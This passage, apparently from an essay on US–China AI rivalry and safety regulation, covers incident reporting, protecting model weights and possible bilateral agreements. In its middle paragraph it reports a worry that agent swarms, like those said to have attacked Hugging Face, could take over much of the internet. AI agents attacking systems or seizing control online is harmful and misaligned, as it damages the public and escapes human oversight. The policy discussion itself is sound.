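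The objection is much stronger against long delays than against other rules. Developers can report incidents and give auditors access without slowing development by months. Requiring them to protect their models from theft would even help preserve the lead, since a rival that stole the weights would catch up immediately.

The other reply is that some accidents would hurt both countries. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. China's government would have no reason to want that, whichever country's agents were responsible. In Tan's model of US–China rivalry, however, the prospect of shared ruin does not by itself stop either side from racing. Shared danger gives both governments a reason to make an agreement, but each still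 needs some assurance that the other will keep it.

The two governments could start with an agreement that requires them to give up little, such as the ban Amodei suggested on using AI to develop biological weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though they created no way to verify it. A ban on AI-designed weapons would also be hard to verify, and a limit on the pace of frontier training would require far larger concessions from both countries.
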